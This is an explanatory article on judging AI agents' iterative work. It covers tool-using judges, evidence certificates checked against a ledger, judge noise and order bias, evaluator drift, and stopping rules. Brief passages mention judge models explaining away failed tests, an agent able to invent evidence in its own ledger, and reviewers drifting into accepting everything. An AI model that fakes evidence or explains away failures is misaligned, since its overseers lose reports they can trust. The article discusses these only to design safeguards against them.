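The inspecting judge took 118 minutes for the full set of evaluations and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes and cost almost as much, $29.63, because nothing selected the relevant material for it. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the human evaluation cost about $1,300.

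The inspecting judge's high agreement with the humans was on individual requirements, but the decision to stop depends on all of them together. For one of the other coding agents, GPT-Pilot, the humans found one of the 55 projects fully complete, while the judge approved three. These numbers are too small to estimate an error rate, but they show how a judge with good average agreement can still end the wrong runs.

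### What later tests showed

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond code. They collected 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent had left it in. The judge could then inspect that state before deciding whether the attempt had succeeded.

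They scored judges by F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's approvals that were correct, and recall, the share of successful attempts that it approved. It is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. With tools, F1 rose by about 13 points for both OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (from 59.0 to 72.4) and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 (from 64.5 to 77.3).

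The gain varied with the material. For GPT-5 mini, it was 31 points on PowerPoint files but less than 2 on databases. This is plausibly because database commands and results are text, so the transcript already contains much of the evidence, whereas a slide's appearance is harder to infer from a list of clicks.

A strong model without tools can judge better than a weaker model that inspects the work with tools. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. The results therefore do not quite support the researchers' conclusion that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. They did not give the strongest models tools because of the cost, so the best combination remained untested.

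These scores are also modest for a judge that has to decide alone. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that approved everything would have a P of 50%, an R of 100% and an F1 of 67%. F1 gives the two kinds of error similar importance, but a stopping judge's false approval ends the run, while its false rejection adds one more round. Anyone choosing such a judge should therefore ask for P and R separately.

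When Shi and colleagues let DeepSeek interact with the computer more times, its scores improved, with the largest gains at the start. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5 mini, whose scores rose from low to medium effort and then fell slightly at high. If the budget for judging is limited, letting the judge inspect the work a few more times seems more useful than having it reason longer about the same evidence.

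Tools matter less when the judge is given all the evidence. You et al. compared five agentic judges, which inspect evidence or work in several steps, with three reasoning models on sets of ready-made answer pairs, where the judge has to pick the better answer. The agentic judges had no consistent advantage. On one set, JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7 and the best reasoning model 67.7. You et al. caution that fixed answer pairs only partly test a judge's ability to find evidence, which is the ability a judge most needs when deciding whether a project has stopped improving.

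Inspection doesn't guarantee that a judge applies the user's standard either. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted neuroscience data into a common format, and two judge agents rated their code with the same rubric as human experts. Even with a correct solution to consult, the judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.50, compared with 0.73 between the two judges. A second, similar judge would have made the verdicts look more trustworthy without bringing them much closer to the experts' view.

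### A program that checks the evidence

A program can often replace the model's judgment when a requirement is exact. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 completed computer tasks that humans had also judged. A hard-coded checker agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. The checker read the final state of the application directly, while the model worked from a record of the agent's steps that often showed only a narrow part of a terminal window.

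The two were much closer on individual requirements, at 97.3% and 92.2%. Small differences grow when a goal has many parts. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 92.2% of requirements would get all ten requirements of a goal right only 44% of the time (0.922¹⁰), compared with 76% for one that is right on 97.3%.

A fixed checker of this kind can be used only when the right final state is known in advance. Nobody has the right answer for a report in advance, but a program can still check whether the agent's evidence supports its answer. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a method for this called evidence-carrying termination. The agent may finish only if it submits a certificate that a program can verify against a record of the run.

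The method needs three documents. Someone other than the agent writes the contract before the run. It lists every answer the agent must give, what the evidence must be about, which dates the evidence must cover, and which calculations are allowed. The ledger records the agent's tool calls, including where each value came from and whether the call succeeded. At the end, the agent writes the certificate, which gives each answer, the ledger entries supporting it, and the calculation that connects them.

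Suppose the bus report has to state the average number of weekday passengers on route 14 in March 2026. The contract asks for that one number, calculated as a mean over 22 weekdays. The agent's certificate gives 412 and cites 22 ledger entries. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It confirms that the certificate contains every required answer and no forbidden extras.
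3. It looks up each cited entry and rejects any that does not exist or that records a failed call.
4. It checks that the entries concern route 14, fall on weekdays in March and number exactly 22.
5. It checks that the contract allows a mean, calculates the mean again, and compares the result with 412 within a set tolerance.

If every check passes, the program returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with a reason code that the agent can use in its next attempt. The program does not test whether the answer sounds plausible.

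Liu first tested the method on snapshots from runs. The test set had 36 tasks, each with one sound version and eight faulty ones. The faults included leaving out an answer, citing data about something else, changing a number after retrieving it, and overlooking an error inside a call that seemed to have worked. The certificate check accepted all 36 sound versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. A model checking its own work accepted 252 of the faulty versions, the same number as a rule that trusted any announcement of completion. A model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty versions, but it also accepted only half of the sound ones. That model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

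A perfect score means less here than usual because Liu designed the faults to break the rules the program enforces. The more useful test let the agents keep working.

### The 576 runs

Liu made 24 new tasks and started each from two points, one with complete evidence and one missing evidence that the agent could still obtain. Liu ran each of four judging arrangements three times from every starting point, for 576 runs in total. Each run allowed four decisions and three further tool calls.

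The main comparison was with a controller built around an existing completion critic. The critic had shortcuts that readily approved completion, and the controller could try to recover when the agent was stuck. Liu excluded two tasks that tested whether the ledger itself could be trusted, which left 66 unfinished and 66 finished starts for each arrangement.

| Judge | Premature stops (of 66 unfinished starts) | Finished with support (of 132 runs) | Sound work sent back (of 66 finished starts) | Decisions per run |
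|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The certificate check stopped prematurely in none of the 66 unfinished starts, while the controller did so in 40. The 95% interval for the difference is 41 to 79 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A rule that never stops would also have no premature stops, so the other columns matter too. The check sent back no sound work and finished slightly more runs with proper support than the controller did.

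Both arrangements approved all 66 finished starts, so their remaining completions must have come from the unfinished starts: 31 for the certificate check (97 − 66) and 26 for the controller (92 − 66). The controller stopped its other 40 runs prematurely, while the certificate check's other 35 ended without a supported answer. The check therefore replaced 40 false completions with 5 more real completions and 35 runs openly left unfinished. That is a good exchange for a report that a council will vote on, but it may not be for a user who needs some answer by morning, unless the loop also returns the best version so far and marks the gaps.

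The check also needed more resources than the controller, averaging 0.90 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time per run, which added about a quarter of a cent. These figures leave out the work of writing the contracts, which would probably take the most resources in a one-off project.

Liu included three types of fault that were not among the original eight. In these cases, the certificate check had no premature stops in 18 runs, and the controller had 6. Supported completions were almost equal, at 31 and 30 of 36. This is some evidence that the method does not depend on one list of faults, but the new faults were still breaches of a contract, and the numbers are small.

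The study used only synthetic tools that returned the same result every time. Its tasks used invented data and took six forms, such as looking up a value, ranking items or comparing two dates. In real projects, web pages change, documents contradict each other and tests sometimes fail for no reason. Every task had a definite answer, so the study did not test how to certify that a recommendation is clear or that a design is attractive. The runs were also too short to reach a plateau.

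The guarantee also depends on the quality of the contract and the ledger. If the contract for the bus report omits school holidays, a certificate can pass with misleading figures. If the spreadsheet is wrong, the program will confirm a wrong number as long as the agent copied it accurately. If the agent can write to the ledger, it can invent its own evidence. Liu also reports that no one has independently reproduced the results yet.

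### Combining the judges

Most projects need more than one kind of judge because their goals mix exact requirements with matters of degree. Running the programs first costs the least. If an old web address is broken, the council's website has not met its goal, and there is no reason to pay for a model to assess the layout. Only a version that passes every program's checks should go to a judge with a browser.

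That judge should not be able to overrule a failed test. Models are good at finding reasons why a failure doesn't matter, and Rajasekaran's evaluator did this in its early runs. If the judge suspects the test is wrong, it can tell the analyst, who can repair the test.

The inspecting judge should work on a separate copy of the site, start with a fresh context and have no permission to change the original. Otherwise it might repair a fault while looking for it and approve a version that exists only in its own session. It should see the goal and the work before the agent's transcript, because the transcript also contains the agent's arguments that it succeeded. The transcript is still useful for checking how the agent worked, such as whether it altered the timetable spreadsheet.

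With these precautions, the choice depends mainly on where the decisive evidence lies and how much a false approval would cost.

| Type of project | Who should judge | What the judge needs | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small task that is easy to undo | The agent, or a second model reading the transcript | Test output printed in the conversation | A test of the wrong version |
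| Code with thorough tests | A program that runs visible and held-out tests | A clean copy of the code, and tests the agent cannot change | A requirement that no test covers |
| Figures drawn from documents or databases | A program that checks an evidence certificate | A contract, and a ledger the agent cannot edit | Errors in the sources or gaps in the contract |
| Report that supports a decision | A certificate check for the figures, then a judge that opens the sources, then a person | The source folder and the decision the report has to serve | Correct figures behind a weak argument |
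| Website or application | Programs for links, speed and errors, then a judge with a browser | A running copy and realistic user tasks | Faults in rarely used features |
| Slides, spreadsheets and other office files | A judge that opens the saved file, with programs for exact requirements | The file as the user will see it | A layout fault that the judge misreads |
| Search for bugs or other rare findings | A judge that reproduces each finding, with a firm budget for the search | A definition of a valid finding | Anything the search did not reach |
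| Essay, visual design or music | A model with written criteria for early rounds, and a person for the final decision | The finished work in a form the judge can perceive | A difference in taste between judge and user |

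## Measuring whether the last round made the work better

Version 14 of the bus report is the best so far, and the agent has just saved version 15. The judge, whichever kind the analyst chose, now has to decide whether round 15 improved the report. It can score version 15 without comparing it to version 14, for example at 82 out of 100. It can also read the two versions side by side, without being told which is newer, and choose the better one. A program can also calculate how much the text changed.

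Scores are easy to track over a night and compare with a threshold, but only if the judge applies the same standard every time. A comparison depends less on a fixed standard because the judge reads both versions at once. But it gives a winner without a margin, so version 15 can win because it has a new cost section or only because it fixed a comma. Measuring the amount of change takes almost no computation, but it is the weakest evidence of quality.

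### Semantic distance

Programs often measure a change in meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the embeddings of two versions, their semantic distance is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when both lists point in the same direction. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

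Swapping a and b doesn't change the distance. Suppose round 15 repairs a muddled recommendation and round 16 restores the muddled version. Both rounds get the same distance, even though only the first improved the work. A better threshold would not fix this, because the formula doesn't take the goal into account.

The size of the distance can also mislead. Correcting the yearly cost from $310,000 to $810,000 changes one digit but could reverse the council's vote, while replacing half the adjectives changes much more of the text without helping any reader. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) makes the same point about edited images, where similarity measures how much an image changed but not whether the edit followed the instruction.

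Semantic distance is still useful for deciding when the judge should run a careful comparison. If it stays near zero for several rounds, the agent is probably making only cosmetic changes. Some stopping rules end the run at that point, but the distance can be just as small when the agent is stuck as when the report is finished.

### How noise creates false records

A judge that scores the same version twice may give two different scores. Suppose the agent writes 20 versions that are all equally good, and each gets one independent, noisy score. Version k sets a record if its score is the highest of the first k. Since the versions are equally good, the chance of that is 1/k (ignoring ties), and the expected number of records after version 1 is

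1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20 ≈ 2.6

Even if the work never improves, between two and three later rounds will appear to improve it, on average. Over the 54 rounds that fit into the analyst's night, the average is about 3.6. Each false record also resets any count of rounds without improvement.

The noise that created false signs of progress early in the run also pushes the record score above the work's true quality. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. With a true quality of 80 and a standard deviation of 3 points, the record would be about 85.6. If round 21 then produces a version with a true quality of 82, a single score for that version has only about a 12% chance of beating 85.6, so the judge would probably reject a real improvement.

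The judge can average several readings of each version instead. To detect a true gain of δ when single readings have a standard deviation of σ, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / δ²

independent readings. The 1.645 limits the risk of announcing a gain that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that does. With σ = 3 and δ = 2, n is about 28, or 56 readings for one decision. A 4-point gain needs only 7 readings per version, while a 1-point gain needs 112.

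To find σ for her own judge, an analyst can have it score one version 20 times, each in a fresh session, and calculate the standard deviation. The result varies a lot between judges. When Huang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate the same image edits again, its ratings on a ten-point scale moved by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. Those of another model, Kimi K2.5, moved by about 0.2.

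### What repeated readings cannot remove

Averaging works only on errors that differ from one reading to the next. A reading can be split into three parts:

reading = true quality + the judge's error about this version + random noise

Averaging n readings divides the variance of the random noise by n, but it doesn't reduce an error the judge makes every time it reads a version. Suppose the judge scores confident prose too highly, and in round 15 the agent deletes every "probably" from the report. The report is no better, but the judge gives it 2 extra points on every reading. With 28 readings per version, the judge will wrongly announce a gain about 80% of the time, and with 100 it will almost always do so.

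*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The standard deviation was about 43 points for random variation between readings and about 59 for disagreement specific to a particular judge and essay. Averaging 28 readings would reduce the random part to about 8 points but leave the disagreement at 59.

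Some of a judge's bias cancels in a comparison. The models differed widely in severity, with average scores up to 219 points apart, but a severe judge marks down both versions, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. Successive drafts also resemble each other more than essays by different students do, so their scores probably share some of the other error too. The dangerous bias is a preference for whatever the agent has just changed. A second model may have the same preference, so the judge needs a different kind of evidence to detect it, such as a held-out check.

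### How consistent judges are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. Both answers in each pair were good, so the pairs are a reasonable stand-in for successive drafts. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while 28% got a verdict that differed from the majority in more than one trial in five. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so order rather than chance may explain some of these differences.

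The two models also scored every answer separately, and the average scores in a pair differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of ten. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. That may be right, but the answers averaged above nine out of ten, which left little room on the scale to show a difference. Without an outside standard, the study cannot establish whether the differences were real. Either way, the safe approach for a stopping judge is to allow ties and repeat the comparison. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, although that verdict could itself be wrong.

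Other tests show that a judge's consistency depends on what it is judging. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, repeated each judgment ten times and found that the judge's noise was about as large as the gap between systems ranked next to each other. Successive versions of a project are similarly close in quality. On recorded agent runs, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found judges much more consistent, especially about concrete matters such as whether the agent had worked efficiently, though they were less consistent about the quality of its plans.

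### The order of the versions

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still choose answers by their position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for self-agreement across repeated runs, but the rate at which it chose the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A test that only repeated the question with the answers in the same order would give such a judge a high score and miss its bias.

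Huang and colleagues separated the two effects by asking five judges to compare image edits. Repeating the same question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Swapping the two images reversed up to 60.9%. Qwen 3.5 had the highest rate in both tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least affected by order but the most easily moved by irrelevant cues when it gave scores. An analyst should therefore test a judge on the kind of task she will use it for, whether comparing or scoring.

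The direction of the bias is hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first answer in Yagubyan's trials, but the second when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Swapping the summaries changed its verdict in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it favoured whichever summary came second. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 794 of 908. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), most of eight judges also tended to favour the second text, but GPT-5.4 had no detectable preference, so order bias isn't inevitable.

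Scoring one version at a time only partly avoids the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a rubric changed which answer scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. The judge should at least use the same rubric order for both versions, or reshuffle the rubric for each reading and average the results.

### A fair comparison of two versions

To compare versions 14 and 15 fairly, the program around the judge can take these steps:

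1. It copies both drafts into empty folders under neutral names and removes dates, round numbers and the agent's notes about its changes.
2. In a fresh session, the judge reads both drafts and says which one serves the goal better, or that the difference is too small to matter.
3. In another fresh session, the judge does the same with the order reversed.
4. The program counts a win only if the same draft wins in both orders.
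5. If the judge also gives scores, it scores both drafts again. The program never compares a new score with an old record.

Hiding the round number matters because a label such as "version 15" suggests progress. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels that made an answer look recent shifted verdicts towards it, and the judges rarely mentioned the label in their explanations, so reading the explanations would not reveal the bias. Removing the label is also easier than subtracting a fixed correction, which wouldn't work well because the label's effect varies between documents. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested labels on identical texts and found that 57% of the effect persisted from one document to another for OpenAI's Sol and 62% for Google's Argon, but only 19% for Anthropic's Sonnet.

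The agent's notes can similarly bias the judge. When Huang and colleagues falsely told judges that most other evaluators preferred a certain edit, every judge chose that edit more often. A note such as "users found this draft much clearer" could make a judge favor a report in the same way.

Counting only verdicts that stay the same when the order of a pair is swapped removes some of the least reliable ones. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where they kept their choice after a swap, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where they changed it. The stable verdicts were better than guesses but still far from reliable.

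If a judge almost always prefers whichever draft it reads second, a version will rarely win in both orders, and most rounds will look like ties. A run of these ties resembles a plateau even if the work is still improving. The program should record "the orders disagreed" separately from "the judge saw no difference", and the analyst should replace a judge whose verdict often changes with the order.

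One swapped pair isn't enough either, because a judge that guesses will choose the new version in both orders a quarter of the time. If the rule requires the judge to choose the new version in both orders for three swapped pairs in a row, the chance falls to 1 in 64.

A comparison doesn't measure the size of an improvement, so the judge should also state what the new draft adds. If that is less than the minimum gain set in the goal, the program keeps version 14.

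Even a careful comparison is limited by what the two texts contain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) took 26 early research ideas and paired the version that the researchers went on to carry out with a model's quick rewrite. A blind judge compared each pair in both orders. On novelty, it preferred the researchers' version in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3, with no consistent winner in the other 4. Yet it rated the untested rewrite higher in 10 pairs, because a text-only judge often couldn't tell an idea that someone had tried from one that merely sounded good.

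### "No gain detected" and "no gain worth having"

If the judge finds no significant difference between versions 14 and 15, round 15 may have achieved nothing, or the judge may have taken too few readings to detect its effect. Only the first is a reason to consider stopping.

An equivalence test separates them, with the minimum gain from the goal as its margin m. The judge estimates the difference between the versions and calculates a 90% confidence interval around it:

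interval = average difference ± 1.645 × σ × √(2/n)

If the whole interval lies between −m and +m, the versions are practically equivalent. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests because it separately rules out a gain as large as m and a loss as large as m. A stopping judge mainly needs the interval's upper end, which shows how large the gain could still be.

The table uses a margin of 2 points and a noise of 3.

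| Readings per version | Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | +1.8 | +0.5 to +3.1 | Version 15 is better, though perhaps by less than 2 points |
| 28 | +1.0 | −0.3 to +2.3 | Undecided |
| 28 | +0.2 | −1.1 to +1.5 | Any gain is too small to matter |
| 5 | +0.2 | −2.9 to +3.3 | Undecided |

The last two rows have the same average difference, but only the judge with 28 readings can conclude that the gain was too small to justify the round. With 12 readings or fewer, the interval is too wide for the margin, so the judge could never reach that conclusion. If the versions are truly equal, 28 readings give an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain. It takes 39 readings to have the same chance of ruling out a 2-point loss as well.

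Sunkavalli's study includes a real example of an undecided result. It tested whether replacing Meta's Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 changed how well the judge agreed with human graders, and it set 0.02 on the agreement scale as the margin beyond which a change would matter. The interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. It included zero, so the test detected no change, but it also extended past the margin, so a change that mattered was still possible.

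### Checking after every round

If each check has a 5% risk of a false gain and the judge runs 20 independent checks on work that isn't improving, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted risk by the number of checks. To keep the overall risk at 5% over 20 checks, each check may have a risk of only 0.25%. This works even when the checks are not independent, which is useful because many of them involve the same best version. But detecting a 2-point gain now takes about 60 readings per version instead of 28. A judge that makes this careful check only four times during the night needs about 43.

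The risk of missing a real gain also accumulates over rounds. Suppose each of five rounds brings a true gain of 2 points. A judge that has an 80% chance of detecting each gain, and stops the first time it detects none, has a 67% chance of stopping too early (1 − 0.8⁵). If it stops only after ruling out a gain of 2 points, the risk is 5% per round, or 23% over the five. A judge that can end the run after any round still needs a per-round limit stricter than 5%.

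Adding readings until the answer looks clear is another form of repeated checking. The analyst should fix the number of readings before the run, or use a statistical method designed for checking the data as it comes in.

### When the standard moves

All these calculations assume that the judge applies one standard throughout the run, but that standard can change without anyone on the project deciding it should. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the same essays lost an average of 133 points out of 1,000. If a provider made such a change partway through the run, later drafts of the bus report could score lower than earlier ones even if they were no worse.

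The remedy is to keep the judge on one model version where the provider allows it, and to rescore the same small set of texts at intervals. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five model changes with at least 86% probability. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Sometimes a moving standard is deliberate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better AI agents in which the evaluator improves along with the agents. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do, and to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help.

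In this system, a model edits the code of existing agents to create new ones, and the search keeps them all in an archive. Some of the agents write research papers, mathematical proofs or software. Others review that work, and the same search improves the reviewers. Three rules stop the standard from drifting:

- Between two checkpoints, one frozen reviewer judges all the work.
- At a checkpoint, a new reviewer can take over only if it does better on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The old reviewer wins ties.
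- After a takeover, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It scores old work again only when the search returns to it.

The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so over a run of B evaluations the program redoes at most about 2B evaluations. If the reviewer could change after every evaluation, the work would grow with B².

The researchers tested what happens without these rules. When they kept the old scores, the new reviewer hardly changed the ranking of the archive, and replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores piled up. When they never replaced the reviewer, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers. A stopping judge that relied on this reviewer would have received a perfect score, with no room for improvement, although the reviewer was right on only 78% of the anchor papers.

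A better score on the anchor did not always make a reviewer more useful. In the software experiment, the early replacements did better on the anchor but still accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed their tests. Only the last reviewer was much stricter. On 337 changes that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the changes that passed, down from 89%, so as a stopping judge it would have sent back more than half of the correct work.

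The evidence that a moving standard produces better agents is mixed. The best coding agent passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search with a fixed evaluation, a difference of only two tasks. The difference for papers was larger. At about the same cost, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% of those from the other writer. However, no human experts rated those papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writer.

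Iacob and colleagues also warn that a weak or biased anchor lets the reviewers drift, and that a good one confines them to what it can measure. Their statistical guarantee weakens with repeated checking. Each winner's quality has at most a 5% chance of falling below its stated lower bound, so the guaranteed minimum probability that all the bounds hold for L winners is 1 − 0.05L, which falls to zero at 20 winners.

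The rule about erasing scores is useful even for a single report. If the analyst adds a criterion about disabled passengers after round 20, the 84 that version 14 earned under the old rubric can't be compared with scores under the new one. The judge has to score version 14 again under the new rubric before it can decide whether version 21 is better.

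## Deciding when to stop and which version to keep

A judge that can tell whether version 21 beats version 14 still needs a rule for deciding when to stop after a night of such comparisons. The simplest rules depend only on the time or money spent. The most demanding rule requires the price of another round, the value of each point gained and a forecast of the next version's score. A good loop combines several rules, because each of them sometimes triggers too soon or not at all.

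### Hard limits

Every loop needs a limit on rounds, money or time, because any stopping rule that depends on the agent's output can fail to trigger. But such a limit is a poor guide to when the bus report is finished.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 projects built on language-model agents for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In LiteRAG, for example, a planner asks a model for a plan until the program can parse the answer. The program doesn't count the attempts, so it will keep making paid calls as long as the model returns malformed plans. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so each call is longer than the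 last.

All 68 loops lacked a strong limit, although common agent frameworks offer settings for one. Hou and colleagues found these faults by analysing code, so they don't know how often the loops fail to stop in use. The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but the search left out loops where the code doesn't show that progress has stopped, such as an agent that keeps swapping synonyms.

If each round is limited to 20 turns but an evaluator can keep starting new rounds, the total number of turns has no limit. The analyst should therefore set her limits in the outer loop, which repeats the rounds, and count the judge's own calls towards the budget.

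### Thresholds and patience

A threshold rule stops when a version reaches a set score. It works well if the user wants that score and the agent can reach it. In one run of Li's Lighthouse experiment, Claude Code met the target on its first try, raising a broken page to 98 for $0.35. In the run with the artificial delay, the score stuck at 89, short of the target, and the last $2.84, two-thirds of the bill, added nothing. Each turn in that run cost more than the one before because the transcript kept growing, and the evaluator's calls came to $0.67.

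This was a single trial, published by an investor, on a page built to make the loop fail, so two-thirds is not a typical rate of waste. But any threshold rule has the same weakness when the score stays just below the target.

A patience rule handles that case by stopping the loop after a set number of rounds in a row without measured improvement. With a patience of three, Li's loop would have ended three rounds after it reached 89, unless noise in the score had reset the count.

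The patience a stopping rule needs depends on how often real gains come. If each round has an independent chance p of a worthwhile gain, the chance of n rounds in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that below 5%, the rule needs a patience of 5 rounds when p is one half and 14 rounds when p is one fifth, which would cost $42 at $3 a round.

The program should also compare each new version with the one that last reset the count, so that small gains add up. Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 1 point and the report improves by 0.4 points a round. If the program compares each version only with the one before, no gain reaches 1 point and it stops after three rounds, although the report is 1.2 points better.

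### Two signals at once

A program can guard against a fluke in one signal by requiring a second before it stops. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent writes proposals for telescope time and another reviews them. After each round, a program called the decision gate compares the new draft with the previous one. It ends the loop if the drafts' cosine similarity exceeds 0.90 and the score has improved by less than one point, or after three rounds regardless.

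The researchers added the similarity test because the writing agent sometimes answered criticism with near-duplicate text. They require both signals because random variation in either one could end the loop too early. Either signal can also keep the loop going on its own. Correcting one wrong fare in the bus report leaves the text almost identical, so only the score can prevent a stop. If the agent replaces much of the report with different material that is no better, the similarity can stay below 0.90, and only the three-round limit ends the run.

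The first revision lowered the average score by 0.99 points but raised the reviewer's acceptance rate from about 33% to 99%. The second lowered the score by another 0.09 points and raised the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues interpret this as strong early improvement followed by diminishing returns. But the reviewer's scores and acceptance decisions moved in opposite directions, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality. Based on the average scores, even the first revision would have counted as stagnation under the score test.

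The reviewer was also bad at rejecting weak drafts, a problem that a similarity test can't fix. In its strongest configuration, it recognised 87% of real abstracts that had won time on the Hubble Space Telescope, but rejected only 47% of copies that the researchers had damaged by deleting and shuffling sentences and making details vaguer.

### What one more round is worth

A patience rule doesn't account for the cost of a round or the value of a gain. If a round costs $3 and has a one-in-five chance of a gain worth $10, it returns $2 on average, so the analyst should not run even one round, let alone 14. The alternative is to estimate the value of the next round directly.

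Let b be the score of the best version so far, and let X be the score of the next version. Suppose X follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If X turns out lower than b, the loop keeps the old version, and the analyst has lost only the price of the round. The gain is therefore max(0, X − b), and its average is

E[max(0, X − b)] = ∫ (x − b) f(x) dx, taken from b upwards,

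where f is the density of X. Splitting x − b into (m − b) + (x − m) gives two integrals. The first is (m − b) times the probability that X exceeds b. With z = (m − b)/s, that probability is Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The second integral works out as s times φ(z), the height of the standard normal curve at z. Together,

expected gain = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z)

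The loop should continue if the expected gain in points, multiplied by the value of a point, is more than a round costs. Suppose the best version scores 78, the next is expected to score 76, a point is worth $2 and a round costs $3. The decision then depends on how much the scores of the agent's versions vary.

| | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| z | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Chance that the next version beats 78 | 31% | 40% |
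| Expected gain | 0.79 points | 2.29 points |
| Value of the gain | $1.58 | $4.58 |
| Decision at $3 a round | Stop | Continue |

In both columns, the next version is on average two points worse than the analyst's current one. The round in the second column is still worth running because the loop can discard a bad version and keep a good one. If the program overwrote the old file every time, the same round would lose two points on average. Saving the best version therefore affects both when the loop should stop and which version the analyst receives in the morning.

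Both m and s can be estimated from recent rounds, after removing the judge's own noise. If recent scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 3, the quality of the drafts has a standard deviation of about √(25 − 9) = 4. The best draft should be scored again and the new score used, because the score that made it the best was partly luck.

A few rounds give only a rough estimate of s. Under the usual assumptions of independent, normally distributed scores, an estimate of 4 from five rounds has a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 11.5. The decision in this example switches at 5.9, which is inside that interval, so five rounds are not enough to settle it. A well-designed program calculates the gain for a low, a middle and a high value of s. If all three gains are too small to justify another round, it can stop. If only some are, it can use the patience rule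 to decide.

Code should do this arithmetic. According to *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), even small language models can weigh uncertainty against cost in a toy problem, but in two realistic tasks models struggled to reason about costs without help.

### When it is enough to look one round ahead

In one well-studied case, the rule loses nothing by ignoring everything after the next round. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this case in 1979 as Pandora's problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size and a fee for opening it. She may stop at any time and take the best prize she has found.

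Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, the prize in hand at which the expected extra gain from opening the box equals its fee. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that this value depends only on the box's fee and distribution of prizes. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

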